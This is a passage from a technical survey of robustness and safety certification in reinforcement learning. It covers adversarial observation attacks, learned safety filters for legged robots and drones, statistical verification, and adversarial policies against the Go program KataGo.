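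The weaker attacks miss these sequences because many of them choose the most harmful change for the current step. PGD, for example, only tries to change the next action, and Oikarinen and colleagues found that it sometimes increases the score. A learned attacker can do slightly less harm now to put the agent in a worse position later. Zhang and colleagues observed this difference on Ant in 2021. An older attack made an ordinary agent stop moving and score 268, while the learned attack made it run backward and score −872.

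Learned attackers can be far from optimal. On the 5 × 5 grid, the worst-case agent scored −159 on average against attackers that knew only its true position. When Venkatesh and colleagues also gave the attackers the agent's set of possible cells, its average score fell to −435. In 268 of 500 training runs, the agent did worse with no attack than against any of the 21 learned attackers. An optimal attacker would do at least as much harm as no attack, because it could always report the true cell.

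Using more attackers helps with poor settings, but not with a weakness they all share. On CartPole, the attacker received a useful signal only when the pole fell. In four of five runs against the worst-case agent, the attacker never made the pole fall during its own training, so it had nothing to learn from. The agent's perfect scores in those runs are therefore not evidence that it was robust.

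## Experiments with safety values learned against a disturbance

The attacks in the previous section corrupted what the agent sees. In this section, the robot knows its own state, but a disturbance pushes it. The Isaacs equation then gives the exact safety value, but grid methods can solve it only for up to about six state variables. A walking robot needs 30 to 50, according to *Gameplay Filters* (Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, 2024). Researchers therefore replace the grid with a neural network and train it on simulated runs in which a second network pushes the robot. This works for much larger systems, but the network only estimates the safety value, so any guarantee has to come from a further check.

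### A critic and two actors

The usual method trains three networks together. The critic Q(x, u, d) estimates the smallest distance to failure from state x onward if the controller applies u and the disturbance applies d. One actor chooses the control and learns to raise this estimate, while the other chooses the disturbance and learns to lower it. After each simulated step to a new state x′, training moves the critic's estimate toward

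(1 − γ) g(x′) + γ min{ g(x′), Q(x′, u′, d′) },

where g is the distance to failure in a given state, and u′ and d′ are the actors' next choices. With γ = 1 this is the Isaacs equation, except that the actors' choices stand in for the best control and the worst disturbance.

A γ below 1 makes the iteration a contraction, but it also makes the value too high. The discounted value mixes in the current distance to failure, which is never smaller than the smallest distance still to come. Suppose the cart will stay 4 m from the stairs for 100 steps and then unavoidably end up 1 m past the edge. Its true safety value is −1 m, but at γ = 0.99 the discounted value is about +2.2 m. The sign is correct only when γ exceeds about 0.998.

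*Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Disturbances* proves that the discounted value approaches the true one as γ approaches 1, and that training converges if a table replaces the networks. The tabular algorithm repeatedly computes the current controller's exact worst-case value in every state and then improves the controller. The values never fall from one round to the next, and they converge to the optimal values, which identify the largest set of states that any controller can keep safe. The convergence proof doesn't cover the neural version, which doesn't compute an exact worst case, so its zero violations on classic control tasks are only an observed rate.

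### ISAACS and MAGICS

A controller and a disturbance that train against each other can cycle through the same strategies. For example, the controller may learn to resist pushes from the left, then lose that resistance after the disturbance switches to pushing from the right. *ISAACS* (Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, 2022) takes two measures against this.

- Training updates the critic and the disturbance several times for each update of the controller. In the Isaacs equation the disturbance moves second, so it should always be close to its best response to the current controller.
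- A leaderboard keeps the best controllers and disturbances from earlier in training. Every so often, all saved controllers play against all saved disturbances, and the program drops the worst performers. Each training episode draws its disturbance from the leaderboard, and disturbances that win more often are more likely to come up.

Hsu and colleagues do not prove that this training converges. *MAGICS* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) proves local convergence for its own method. (This is not the Wang who gave the sample bounds for KL sets.) In that method, the disturbance again learns faster than the controller, and each critic update accounts for how both actors will respond to it. If training starts close enough to an equilibrium and the learning rates differ enough, the networks converge to that equilibrium with probability 1.

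At such an equilibrium, a large change to the disturbance network might make it more harmful, although no small change does. There is also no practical way to tell whether training has started close enough to the equilibrium. The proof assumes that errors in the gradient estimates average out to zero, but they may not in the more sample-efficient version of the program, which approximates some second derivatives. This approximation reduces the computation for an update from 10.5 to 1.8 times that of ordinary training.

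*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses MAGICS for a game between two robots, with 62 observed quantities and 12 action dimensions. The disturbance is the opposing robot, which tries to make the other one fail. The local guarantee is the same.

### Why a learned value is not a certificate

The critic can be wrong because it is an approximation. Hsu and colleagues measured this error on a simulated car with five state variables, few enough to compute a grid solution with 91 million values for comparison. The critic had a false-safe rate of 1.4 percent and a false-unsafe rate of 20.4 percent. The false-safe rate is low for a network with less than a thousandth as many parameters as the grid has values. But a safety filter has to decide mainly near the boundary of the safe set, where such errors are most likely, and a task policy that takes the shortest route may repeatedly drive the car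 there.

A weak disturbance actor causes a different error. The critic learns the value against that actor, so the value is too optimistic if a worse disturbance exists. For the cart that was 14 m from the stairs at 10 m/s, if the disturbance can cancel 2 m/s² of braking but the actor has learned to cancel only 1 m/s², the critic will converge to +1.5 m instead of the true −2.7 m.

A tournament in the MAGICS paper shows that this happens in practice. The task was to swing up a pendulum and keep it upright. The MAGICS controller won 78.8 percent of 500 games against the disturbance it had trained with, but only 67.4 percent against a disturbance from a simplified version of the algorithm, so the disturbance it had trained with was not the worst one.

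Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, report a much larger failure. They trained ISAACS to fly a quadrotor with 13 state variables through a gate. The critic labeled 68 percent of random starting states safe, but the controller did not stay safe from any of them. ISAACS was the baseline in this comparison, and its developers might have tuned it better. Still, nothing in the learned value revealed the problem.

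### Checking all disturbances along a planned path

A weak controller makes the safety value too low, which is harmless, but a weak disturbance makes it too high. Hsu and colleagues therefore keep the learned controller but replace the learned disturbance with the full disturbance set. Their safety filter checks each action before the car takes it.

1. Simulate the proposed action, followed by H steps of the learned safety controller, without any disturbance.
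2. Compute a simple feedback law that steers the car back toward this path.
3. Around each point of the path, compute a region that contains every position the disturbances could push the car to under this feedback law.
4. If no region touches an obstacle and the feedback law stays within the control limits, allow the action. Otherwise, continue with the last plan that passed the check.

Hsu and colleagues prove that once a plan has passed, the car stays safe for at least H + 1 steps against every disturbance in the set. If the regions also end inside an area where a known controller can stay safe indefinitely, the guarantee has no time limit. Both guarantees hold no matter how bad the learned controller is, because a bad controller only makes the check fail more often.

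They tested the filter from 395 starting states in which the task policy alone would have crashed but the learned controller could avoid a crash. The disturbance was the worst one from the grid solution, with a bound of 0.1 on each of the car's five state equations. The table gives averages over three training runs.

| What the filter checks | Safe runs |
|---|---|
| Whether the critic's value is positive | 94% |
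| Whether the critic's value is above 0.05 | 100% |
| One simulated run against the learned disturbance | 99% |
| All disturbances, 50 steps ahead | 100% |

These are observed rates, and only the last filter also has a proof. The program did not quite meet the proof's conditions. The theorem requires a bound on the error from approximating the car's motion by linear equations, but the program enlarged the disturbance set by 5 percent instead. The threshold of 0.05 did equally well here, but choosing it took trial and error, which is difficult before a robot has been deployed. Nguyen and colleagues also report that checking all disturbances made the filter intervene about five times as often as an ideal filter would.

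### Playing out a match before each action

The regions become too large to be useful for a robot with 36 state variables. The gameplay filter of Nguyen and colleagues therefore simulates a single run from the robot's current state. The simulation applies the proposed action, then runs the learned safety controller against the learned disturbance. If the simulated robot reaches a stable stance without falling, the filter allows the action. Otherwise the safety controller takes over. A simulation can take longer than one control step, so the filter decides only once every few steps.

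The stable stance matters because a known controller can hold it indefinitely. In simulation, shortening the lookahead made this filter intervene more often but caused no falls. When the lookahead was short, a filter that checked only whether the robot fell within it did worse than no filter, because it allowed actions that led to falls later. Controllers trained only to avoid falling also failed on the real robot, where they overreacted and flipped it over almost immediately.

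The filter relies on the idea that a controller that is safe against the worst disturbance is also safe against all others. The learned disturbance may not be the worst one, so safety against it does not prove safety against every disturbance. On the simulated car, Hsu and colleagues found that simulating the learned controller against the learned disturbance wrongly predicted safety in 12 percent of the states where the controller fails in the true worst case.

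Nguyen and colleagues tested the filter on two four-legged robots, the Ghost Robotics S40 and the Unitree Go2. In training, the disturbance could push the torso with up to 50 N, roughly the weight of a 5 kg mass. In the trials, a person pulled on the robot while it walked, and it counted as a failure if any part of the robot other than a foot touched the ground.

| Runs without a failure | Gameplay filter | Critic's value as filter | No filter | Manufacturer's controller |
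|---|---|---|---|---|
| S40, tugs | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 | not tested |
| S40, irregular terrain | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | not tested |
| Go2, tugs | 8 of 10 | not tested | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Many of the tugs exceeded the training bound. With the gameplay filter, the S40 withstood 53 of 56 tugs, including 33 of the 35 below about 55 N. All its falls were outside the bound, although the lowest peak force in a failed run, 52.7 N, only just exceeded it. The Go2 failed only at forces above 104 N and withstood a tug of 215 N.

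These are all observed rates from small samples. The Go2 had no failures in the five runs that stayed within 50 N, but at 95 percent confidence its true failure rate could be as high as 45 percent. The manufacturer's controller also survived all five of its runs within the bound. Nguyen and colleagues warn that nobody can repeat a tug exactly, so the comparison is only rough. On irregular terrain, the filter also increased the S40's average time to reach the goal from 16 seconds to 41.

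The trials support training against an adversary instead of random pushes. The S40's adversarially trained controller withstood forces of 100 to 150 N, depending on the direction, while one trained with random disturbances withstood only 43 to 72 N. Random pushes rarely come close to the worst possible push, especially if the disturbance has many dimensions.

Wang and colleagues also pulled on a Go2, using the critic's value as the filter. Their controller, also trained with forces of up to 50 N, withstood 25 seconds of tugging that peaked above 120 N, while an ISAACS controller fell at a lower force. They report no failure rate, so the test doesn't show how reliably the controller withstands such forces.

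### Correcting the action instead of replacing it

The filters above leave the task policy alone until the last moment and then take over completely. With a learned value, the last moment may be too late, and the robot may also switch rapidly back and forth between the two controllers. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, instead limit how fast the safety value V may shrink. At each step, their filter looks for the control closest to the proposed one that satisfies

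min over d of Q(x, u, d) ≥ βV(x),

where β is a number between 0 and 1 (the paper also allows other functions of V). With β = 0.9, a cart with a safety value of 4 m may lose at most 0.4 m in the next step, and one with a value of 1 m at most 0.1 m. The filter therefore begins with small corrections well before the edge.

If Q and V are exact, the robot stays safe forever, for much the same reason as under the Isaacs equation. The best control always satisfies the condition, and any control that satisfies it keeps the robot in the safe set. The filter doesn't need equations of motion because Q already accounts for the control and the disturbance.

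The robot has only learned versions of Q and V. It also has no time to search for the worst d for every control it considers, so another network supplies d based on the state and the control. Oh and colleagues train this network against controllers from several training runs, because otherwise the filter might pick controls for which the network had never learned a harmful response. For the learned filter, they prove only that a control that passes against this network also passes against disturbance networks with similar parameters, provided that none of those networks is more harmful, so a very different push could still cause a failure.

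The simulated Go2 faced forces of up to 50 N, applied at any point on the torso and in any direction. Over 50 trials, it stayed safe in 100 percent with the new filter, 38 percent with a filter that switches controllers, and 16 percent without a filter. However, the attacker was the same disturbance network that the new filter uses for its predictions, so those predictions matched the attacks. A newly trained attacker would be a harder test.

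A smaller experiment by Oh and colleagues shows that 20 successful runs are weak evidence that a filter is safe. They compared three filters for a pendulum, each in 20 simulated runs against the worst disturbance for that filter, which they computed on a grid. No run failed, even though one filter used a hand-designed barrier function that is invalid for this pendulum because it ignores the limit on the motor's force.

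*Winning a Won Game* (2026) extends the approach to tasks in which the robot must reach a target and stay safe afterward. In simulation, a Go2 has to jump across a 25 cm gap while a learned disturbance applies forces of up to 30 N. A filter that requires only a safe arrival often gets the robot across, but it may then fall while landing. Adding the requirement to stay safe gave a significantly higher success rate than two other methods. The paper also tests the jump on a real robot, and both sets of results are observed rates.

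### Statistical checks of a learned safe set

If we can simulate the robot quickly, we can test the learned safe set from thousands of random starting states. Suppose none of 10,000 runs fails. If the true failure rate were 0.07 percent, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.9993¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.1 percent. We can therefore say with 99.9 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.07 percent.

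Some runs usually do fail, and the check then has to shrink the safe set. Let δ be the highest value that the network gave to any start that failed, and keep only the states with a value above δ. With N random starts, the probability that a new start has a value above δ and still fails is at most ε, with confidence

1 − (1 − ε)^N.

To see why, take just enough of the highest-valued failing starts to have a total probability of ε. The claim can be wrong only if all N sampled starts missed this group, which happens with probability (1 − ε)^N.

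Scenario optimization derives this bound by treating each simulated run as a constraint on δ, while conformal prediction uses how a new run would rank among the earlier ones. Both methods also allow a few failures, but the bound is then weaker. With 5 failures in 10,000 runs, for example, the bound at 99.9 percent confidence rises from 0.07 to about 0.16 percent.

The result is statistical and applies only to starting positions drawn in the same way as those tested. If we draw the cart's starting positions evenly from the whole hall, the remaining 0.07 percent could all lie next to the stairs, and a cart that makes deliveries there would fail much more often. The result also covers only the disturbance used in the simulations. If that disturbance was learned, a worse one could cause more failures.

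### Learning backward without gradients

In September 2026, Feng and colleagues combined such a check with a different training method. In ISAACS, the critic and both actors train at the same time, so each learns from networks that are still changing. The new method works backward from the end of the run, where the value is the distance to failure. It trains one set of networks for the last stretch, freezes them, and uses their values as the starting point for the stretch before.

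The method also avoids adversarial training of the actors. It applies to systems whose equations are linear in the control and the disturbance, such as many vehicles and drones. In continuous time, the best control and the worst disturbance for such a system are always at their limits. The method therefore simulates one step with each input at its maximum and at its minimum, compares the values of the resulting states, and trains the actors to imitate the better control and the more harmful disturbance. This requires no gradients of the value function, which are often inaccurate. But with discrete time steps, the best control may lie between the limits, so the method doesn't converge to the exact solution.

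Feng and colleagues measure success by verified volume, the share of the state space covered by a subset of the learned safe set that passes a statistical check. The check requires confidence of 1 − 10⁻¹⁰ that at most 1 percent of starting states in the subset lead to failure. About 2,300 sampled starting states are enough if none of the runs fail.

In one benchmark, two cars have to pass each other in a narrow street. The method failed in 286 of 100,000 runs from ordinary traffic situations, and the check verified the entire set of these situations. In the quadrotor task, the check verified 3.65 percent of all states. For comparison, a carefully tuned conventional planner succeeded from only 2.1 percent of random starts, most of which lead to failure whatever the controller does. The verified volume was zero for ISAACS and another neural method.

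The method still makes learning errors even when it works well. On a benchmark with 80 state variables and a known solution, it wrongly included 2.1 percent of the states outside the true set, compared with 25.6 percent for ISAACS.

The method can also use an image as part of its input. In simulated car races, the value function received a map of the track around the car, and the filter kept a badly tuned driving policy free of collisions in 50 trials of 40 seconds each, both on tracks from training and on new ones. Without the filter, the collision rates were 56 percent on the training tracks and 48 percent on the new ones. A small remote-controlled car, with its position tracked by an external motion-capture system, completed 10 laps of a new track at up to 1.5 m/s without a collision, while the unfiltered policy collided three times in its first lap. The verified volumes do not cover these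 races, so the results are observed rates.

### Disturbances that vary from place to place

All the methods so far assume the same bound on the disturbance everywhere. A drone that flies between tall buildings may meet much stronger wind near the ground than above the roofs. If its filter assumes the strongest wind everywhere, the drone may never descend between the buildings. If the filter assumes the wind will stay as it is now, the drone may descend too far to get back out.

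*From Space to Time* (Tonkens, Yip and colleagues, 2025) treats a disturbance's change over distance as a change over time. If the drone flies at no more than 5 m/s, and the wind's effect grows by at most 0.1 units per meter, the effect can grow by at most 0.5 units per second. Before the flight, a network learns safety values for disturbances that grow at various rates. During the flight, the filter measures the current disturbance and how fast it is growing. Suppose the disturbance is now 1 unit and cannot exceed 3. At a growth rate of 0.5 units per second, the drone has 4 seconds to reach a region where it can stay safe even in the strongest wind, such as the sky above the buildings. The filter corrects any action that would prevent the drone from getting there in time.

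This filter is safe however the wind varies within the assumed limits, provided that the value function is exact and the filter uses the highest possible growth rate. Tonkens and colleagues consider this too cautious and use the recently measured growth rate instead. This removes the guarantee, because the wind may start to grow faster.

The experiment compared five filters on a simulated drone with four state variables, few enough for a grid solution. Each filter had 50 runs in random wind fields, with 10 goals per run.

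| Assumption about the wind | Value function | Runs with a violation | Average closest distance to the goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always at its maximum | Grid | 0% | 1.95 |
| Stays as it is now | Grid | 96% | 1.09 |
| Stays as it is now | Learned | 90% | 1.19 |
| Keeps growing at the measured rate | Grid | 2% | 0.78 |
| Keeps growing at the measured rate | Learned | 34% | 1.02 |

The last two rows are a rare direct measurement of how much learning the value function reduces safety. The two filters follow the same rule and differ only in how they obtained that function, but the filter with the learned one failed 17 times as often. Tonkens and colleagues attribute this largely to errors in the learned value, and many of the violations occurred where there was no strong wind.

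In a hardware test, a small Crazyflie drone with six state variables descended between stacks of boxes. It never crashed in 5 trials with the new filter, but crashed in 4 of 5 with the filter that assumed constant wind. Because the drone is so sensitive to uneven gusts, Tonkens and colleagues used no real wind and instead simulated the disturbance by altering the position readings the drone received.

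## Experiments in which the assumed adversary set is wrong

The drone filter that assumed constant wind failed in almost every run, even with exact safety values, because the wind changed.

A certificate proves a bound for one adversary set, and disturbances outside that set don't invalidate the proof. Engineers want a bound that holds for the real machine, and whether the certificate gives them one depends on how the set differs from the real disturbances.

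| Adversary set | Certificate, applied to the real machine |
|---|---|
| Too small | Can be false, because a stronger disturbance of the same kind may push the value below the bound |
| Wrong shape | True but irrelevant to the changes that occur, and a larger budget may not help |
| Too large | True but costly, because the bound is low or the policy is needlessly cautious |

A policy that acts on camera images may be robust at ε = 1/255, but an operator would be wrong to conclude from this that no barely visible change can cause a failure.

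### Choosing the size of the set

The cart's braking formula shows the effect of assuming the wrong disturbance size. If the certificate assumes that a slope or a wet floor can cancel at most 1 m/s² of braking, the cart may drive toward the stairs at up to 10.6 m/s from 14 m away. If the true figure is 2 m/s², the safe limit is 9.2 m/s, and a cart driving at 10 m/s can fall despite its certificate. Assuming 4 m/s² when the true figure is 1 m/s² halves the permitted speed to 5.3 m/s. If the assumed figure is 5 m/s², the disturbance could cancel all braking, so the filter never lets the cart approach the stairs. Sets that are too large also harm learned policies, such as the CARRL agent that ran away from pedestrians at ε = 2.

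One remedy is to estimate ε from data. Suppose engineers measure the error of the cart's distance sensor n times and set ε to the largest error they find. If past and future errors are equally likely to occur in any order, the largest of n + T errors is equally likely to be any one of them. The next T errors therefore all stay within ε with probability

n / (n + T).

For an episode of 200 readings, 95 percent confidence requires 3,800 measurements. But errors within an episode usually resemble each other, because the lighting and the dirt on the lens persist, so it is better to treat each episode as one observation and record only its largest error. After 19 test episodes, the next episode stays within the largest recorded error with probability 19/20, regardless of how the errors within an episode are related.

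This calculation assumes that new episodes come from the same conditions as the test episodes, so it doesn't cover a camera that deteriorates after the tests or an attacker who chooses the errors. A new policy may also take the cart to places where the sensor works less well. An ε from 19 episodes can miss a rare failure, as can KL sets that exclude unseen outcomes.

### Minor changes to an image that exceed the budget

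Suppose two neighboring pixels on either side of the stairs' edge have brightness 120 and 90, on a scale from 0 to 255. If someone turns up the lights and both values rise by 20, the difference is still 30 and the edge is as visible as before. An ℓ∞ budget of 20 levels covers this change, but it also allows an adversary to set both pixels to 105, which erases the edge. No policy that needs to see this edge can be safe against every change within such a budget.

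A budget of 1 to 3 levels, as in most of the image experiments above, avoids this problem but doesn't cover the brighter lights. A shift of the whole image by one pixel is even harder to cover. Where a black pixel borders a white one, the shift changes a pixel by 255 levels, and a budget of that size allows every possible image.

Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, altered the images given to agents playing Atari games. In BankHeist, an ordinarily trained agent lost at least 98 percent of its score when Korkmaz rotated the image by 1.4 degrees, shifted it by one pixel in each direction, or distorted the perspective so that no corner moved by more than one pixel. These changes require no information about the agent's network, but they did about as much damage as an optimized attack that used the network.

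Korkmaz chose the strength of each change separately for each game, and some of the changes are not minor. The brightness setting for Riverraid multiplies each pixel value by 2.4 and subtracts 275, which turns any pixel with a value below about 115 black.

Korkmaz also tested agents trained with SA-DQN and RADIAL on BankHeist and Pong. At the original settings, nearly every agent's score collapsed, so these results give little evidence about which training is better. In one exception that favored robust training, blurring reduced the SA-DQN agent's BankHeist score by 0.3 percent and the ordinary agent's by 98 percent.

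Korkmaz varied the strength of changes in brightness, contrast, rotation and compression artifacts, and found ordinary agents more robust than adversarially trained ones over a wide range of settings. Brightness shifts between 3.1 and 20, for example, eliminated nearly all of an adversarially trained agent's score but hardly affected the ordinary agent's. The lower end of this range is barely above the usual budgets. These results are a good reason not to treat norm-bounded training as general protection for a camera, although they don't contradict a certificate.

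Korkmaz's explanation is that optimized attacks mainly add fine detail to an image, whereas changes of brightness or perspective affect its coarse structure. Training against the first may make an agent more vulnerable to the second. This is plausible, but the supporting measurements are of the altered images, not of what the networks learned. The comparison also covers only two training methods, from 2020 and 2021.

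One response is to certify robustness to the changes that matter. Oikarinen and colleagues state that RADIAL extends easily to rotations and changes of color or brightness. Brightness is easier to handle because the new image αs + β depends on only two numbers, the contrast α and the brightness β. The first layer of the network is linear in both, so a program can bound the network over a range of α and β instead of a range for every pixel. For a neuron that subtracts one pixel from its neighbor, β cancels. Splitting the ranges is also practical, since dividing each into 100 parts gives 10,000 boxes, which α,β-CROWN can process at once. Rotation is harder because the pixels do not depend linearly on the angle.

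Such a certificate assumes that the list of changes is complete. Separate certificates for brightness and rotation do not cover changes to both at once, and neither covers glare or a smear on the lens.

### Errors that persist over time

A badly calibrated sensor makes nearly the same error at every step. Temporally coupled perturbations, which Liang and colleagues studied in 2024, model this by limiting how fast the error δ can change as well as how large it can be:

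|δ_t| ≤ ε and |δ_t − δ_{t−1}| ≤ κ.

Every sequence that meets both limits also meets the first, so a certificate for all changes of size ε also covers the coupled ones. A policy that has survived some attacks of size ε has no such guarantee, because those attacks may not have included a persistent error.

Suppose the cart estimates its position by adding up speed readings, ten per second, and each reading may be off by 0.1 m/s. Over 100 readings, errors with random signs typically move the estimate by 0.1 m, while a constant error moves it by 1 m.

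In *TCRL*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a coupled attacker for two simulated tasks with a rolling ball. Under its attack, an ordinary constrained policy had an average safety cost of 75.4. Adversarial training reduced the cost to 25.3, though results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 27.7. Their own method, TCRL, reduced it to 3.8 and earned the highest reward. They give figures only for the coupled attack, so we can't tell how much of the 25.3 is due to the coupling.

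TCRL trains a critic to estimate the worst-case cost, much as WocaR-RL does for reward. It also makes rewards less predictable so that an attacker cannot easily learn from them. This second defense assumes that the attacker doesn't already know the reward function. The paper defines the worst-case cost as the maximum over the actions an attacker can induce, but its training loss takes the minimum, which would make the critic too optimistic. The paper's theory therefore does not fully support the low cost found in its experiments.

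If engineers know that real errors change slowly, they can use the smaller coupled set to obtain a higher certificate. The adversary's options then depend on its previous perturbation δ, so the worst-case value becomes a function V(s, δ). The SA-MDP equation otherwise works as before, but it has more variables, and the certificate no longer covers sudden jumps in sensor error.

### Opponents who only make legal moves

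When two agents share an environment, one can harm the other without interfering with its sensors or motors. An adversarial policy is an opponent trained to exploit one particular agent. Gleave and colleagues (2020) studied such opponents in simulated contests between humanoids, where the victims had learned by playing against copies of themselves (self-play). Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) write in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that an adversary in these contests can often win by causing only small changes in the victim's actions.

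The humanoids were not especially skilled, so Wang and colleagues (a different Wang from those in earlier sections) attacked a superhuman agent, the Go program KataGo. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 board and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. KataGo was the strongest public Go program at the time. It combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and the number of visits measures how much it searches before each move.

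The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not access its weights. It trained against a frozen copy of KataGo, learned only from its own moves, and used KataGo's network to predict the replies. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo and then against stronger ones.

The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It was trained with 0.13 percent of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo without search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule against early passing, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. They responded by training a cyclic adversary, which lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 percent for most of the game, often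 until one move before the capture.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Cyclic adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware. Search therefore helps but is not a practical defense. The last result is less precise than the others, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 58 to 84 percent.

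The adversary is a poor Go player that loses to amateurs. A Go expert among the researchers learned its strategy from game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90 percent of games against a KataGo bot. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. For comparison, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, won a match against KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 with a two-stone head start (观察者网, *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI*, 2026).

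In the cyclic attack, KataGo always received the true board, so even a perfect certificate against false observations would have held without protecting it. A larger perturbation budget would make matters worse, because one extra stone is a small change to the board but may decide the game, and a good player should react to it.

In Go, the opponent controls the transition to the next position. Self-play had trained KataGo mainly on replies it would choose itself. The correct adversary set contains every legal reply to every move, which makes Go a robust MDP with rectangular uncertainty. In principle, the robust Bellman equation gives the exact worst case, but Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, too many to compute it. The adversary's results give only an upper bound of about 3 percent on KataGo's worst-case win rate at 4,096 visits.

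An adversary can also remove legal moves. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) studies this attack on agents trained by self-play, mostly in simplified poker. It reports that targeted removal did 2.2 times as much harm as random removal in a game with 50 states and 4.8 times as much in one with 5,531. The agents did not recover with further training.

### Defenses and newly trained opponents

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 percent of its training games from cyclic positions. The original adversary soon lost almost every game. After Wang and colleagues trained it further against the improved KataGo, the adversary won 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits.

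*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested this defense again after KataGo had trained for longer, and also tested two others. One alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The table gives the results of cyclic adversaries newly trained against each defense.

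| Defense | Victim's visits | New adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclic positions in training, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Cyclic positions in training, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defenses made attacks harder. Against the December 2023 version, the adversary's win rate fell to 27 percent at 65,536 visits, according to *Beyond the Board* (2024). After nine rounds, KataGo could beat all the earlier adversaries. A separate attacker, trained with less than 5 percent of the defended program's computation, won 81 percent of games at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096.

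Tseng and colleagues also found a non-cyclic attack in which KataGo gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. This attacker beat the December 2023 version in 91 percent of games at 512 visits, a setting at which KataGo is superhuman.

Defending against a fixed opponent took little computation, but each defense failed to generalize to variations that a human would handle easily. Retraining can succeed only if the collected attacks eventually represent all the important ones. Finding attacks is the bottleneck, since it took 18 times as much computation as the defense over the nine rounds. Faster searches might help. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one, MADRID, which searches for situations that an agent handles badly and does not require training an opponent.

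Tseng and colleagues define robustness without an ε, by whether an agent avoids blunders that humans would avoid, how much computation an attacker needs, and whether more search overcomes the weakness. These measures suit games better than a norm does, but they do not provide a certificate. For example, a more efficient attack algorithm would lower the estimate of how much computation an attacker needs.

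Later work has reported progress against the known attack. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combined convolutional and transformer layers. In a test based on 24 games of the original cyclic adversary, this reduced the attack's estimated success rate from 70 to 24 percent. The paper does not report training a new adversary against the combined network, and earlier defenses also looked good until someone trained new adversaries against them. KataGo's training site lists stronger networks from March and April 2026, but its updates include no results against cyclic attacks. The site's strength ratings come from games between KataGo networks, which may not reveal a weakness the networks share.

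The same problem occurs in other games. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports that card-game agents that were closely matched against each other differed by 28 points against an opponent trained to exploit them, although each defense was tested this way only once. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), exploiters trained to beat fighting-game agents that had learned independently won 96 percent of matches on one side and 91 percent on the other. Training the agents against a varied population of opponents helped, but human players could still win fairly consistently by defending and kicking low at the right moment.

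### Robots trained to be hard to exploit

In September 2026, *Turning Safety into Competence* proposed a method for training robots that are safe and hard to exploit. Exploitability is the minimax value minus the policy's worst-case value, so it is zero when no opponent can push the policy below the minimax value. In the paper's main game, two four-legged robots face each other on a 5.2 × 3 m field, and each tries to reach the other's end first. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision.

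The method first trains a safety filter, then trains the players with the filter on, partly against saved earlier versions. The paper proves that the resulting policies have zero exploitability if the filters are perfect, training reaches an equilibrium, and both players use only safe actions. A perfect filter blocks every unsafe action and never changes a safe one, so any safe strategy that could exploit a player without the filters would also work with them, which contradicts the equilibrium.

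With the trained filter, the robot violated a safety rule in 10 percent of simulated games but won 76.5 percent of games against eight other methods. Its strongest opponent won 11 percentage points more games than it lost, compared with 54 to 75 points for the strongest opponents of the other methods. Adding the filter to those methods only after training made them safer but changed their win rates by at most 7.4 points.

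These figures measure exploitability only against policies from the nine methods. The pool included reckless opponents without filters, but none trained specifically to beat the finished policy. KataGo could also have looked hard to exploit in a tournament of ordinary Go programs.

A real robot also played against a person, in ten rounds as attacker and ten as defender. It won seven rounds in each role, and avoided safety violations in eight rounds as attacker and nine as defender. The person moved in ways that the robot had not encountered in training, so this is some evidence of robustness to unfamiliar play. But ten rounds in each role give an opponent little time to find a weakness, and KataGo's weakness had apparently gone unexploited through three years of public use.

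## Robot experiments in which the hazard is hidden from the sensors

KataGo received the whole board as input, but when a robot works from camera images, those images may not show what makes its situation dangerous, such as the temperature of a pan or the contents of a bottle. If the robot also learns from those images which quantities to track, it may leave out the hazard.

### Latent world models

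Engineers rarely have equations of motion for melting wax or pouring rice. A latent world model learns a substitute from recorded images and actions. Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *AnySafe*, describe the usual safety filter built on such a model, which has four parts:

- An encoder compresses each image into a list of numbers z, called the latent state, usually taking earlier images into account.
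- A dynamics network predicts the next latent state z′ from z and the robot's action.
- A failure classifier ℓ(z), trained on labeled images, is positive for safe states and negative for failures.
- A safety value function V(z) works as in the earlier experiments, but with ℓ(z) in place of the distance to failure.

Apart from discounting, V satisfies the Isaacs equation with no disturbance and with the latent state in place of the true state. A reinforcement-learning algorithm solves this equation approximately, using only runs that the dynamics network predicts. At runtime, the filter replaces an action if V is too low at the predicted next state.

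### When the latent state omits the hazard

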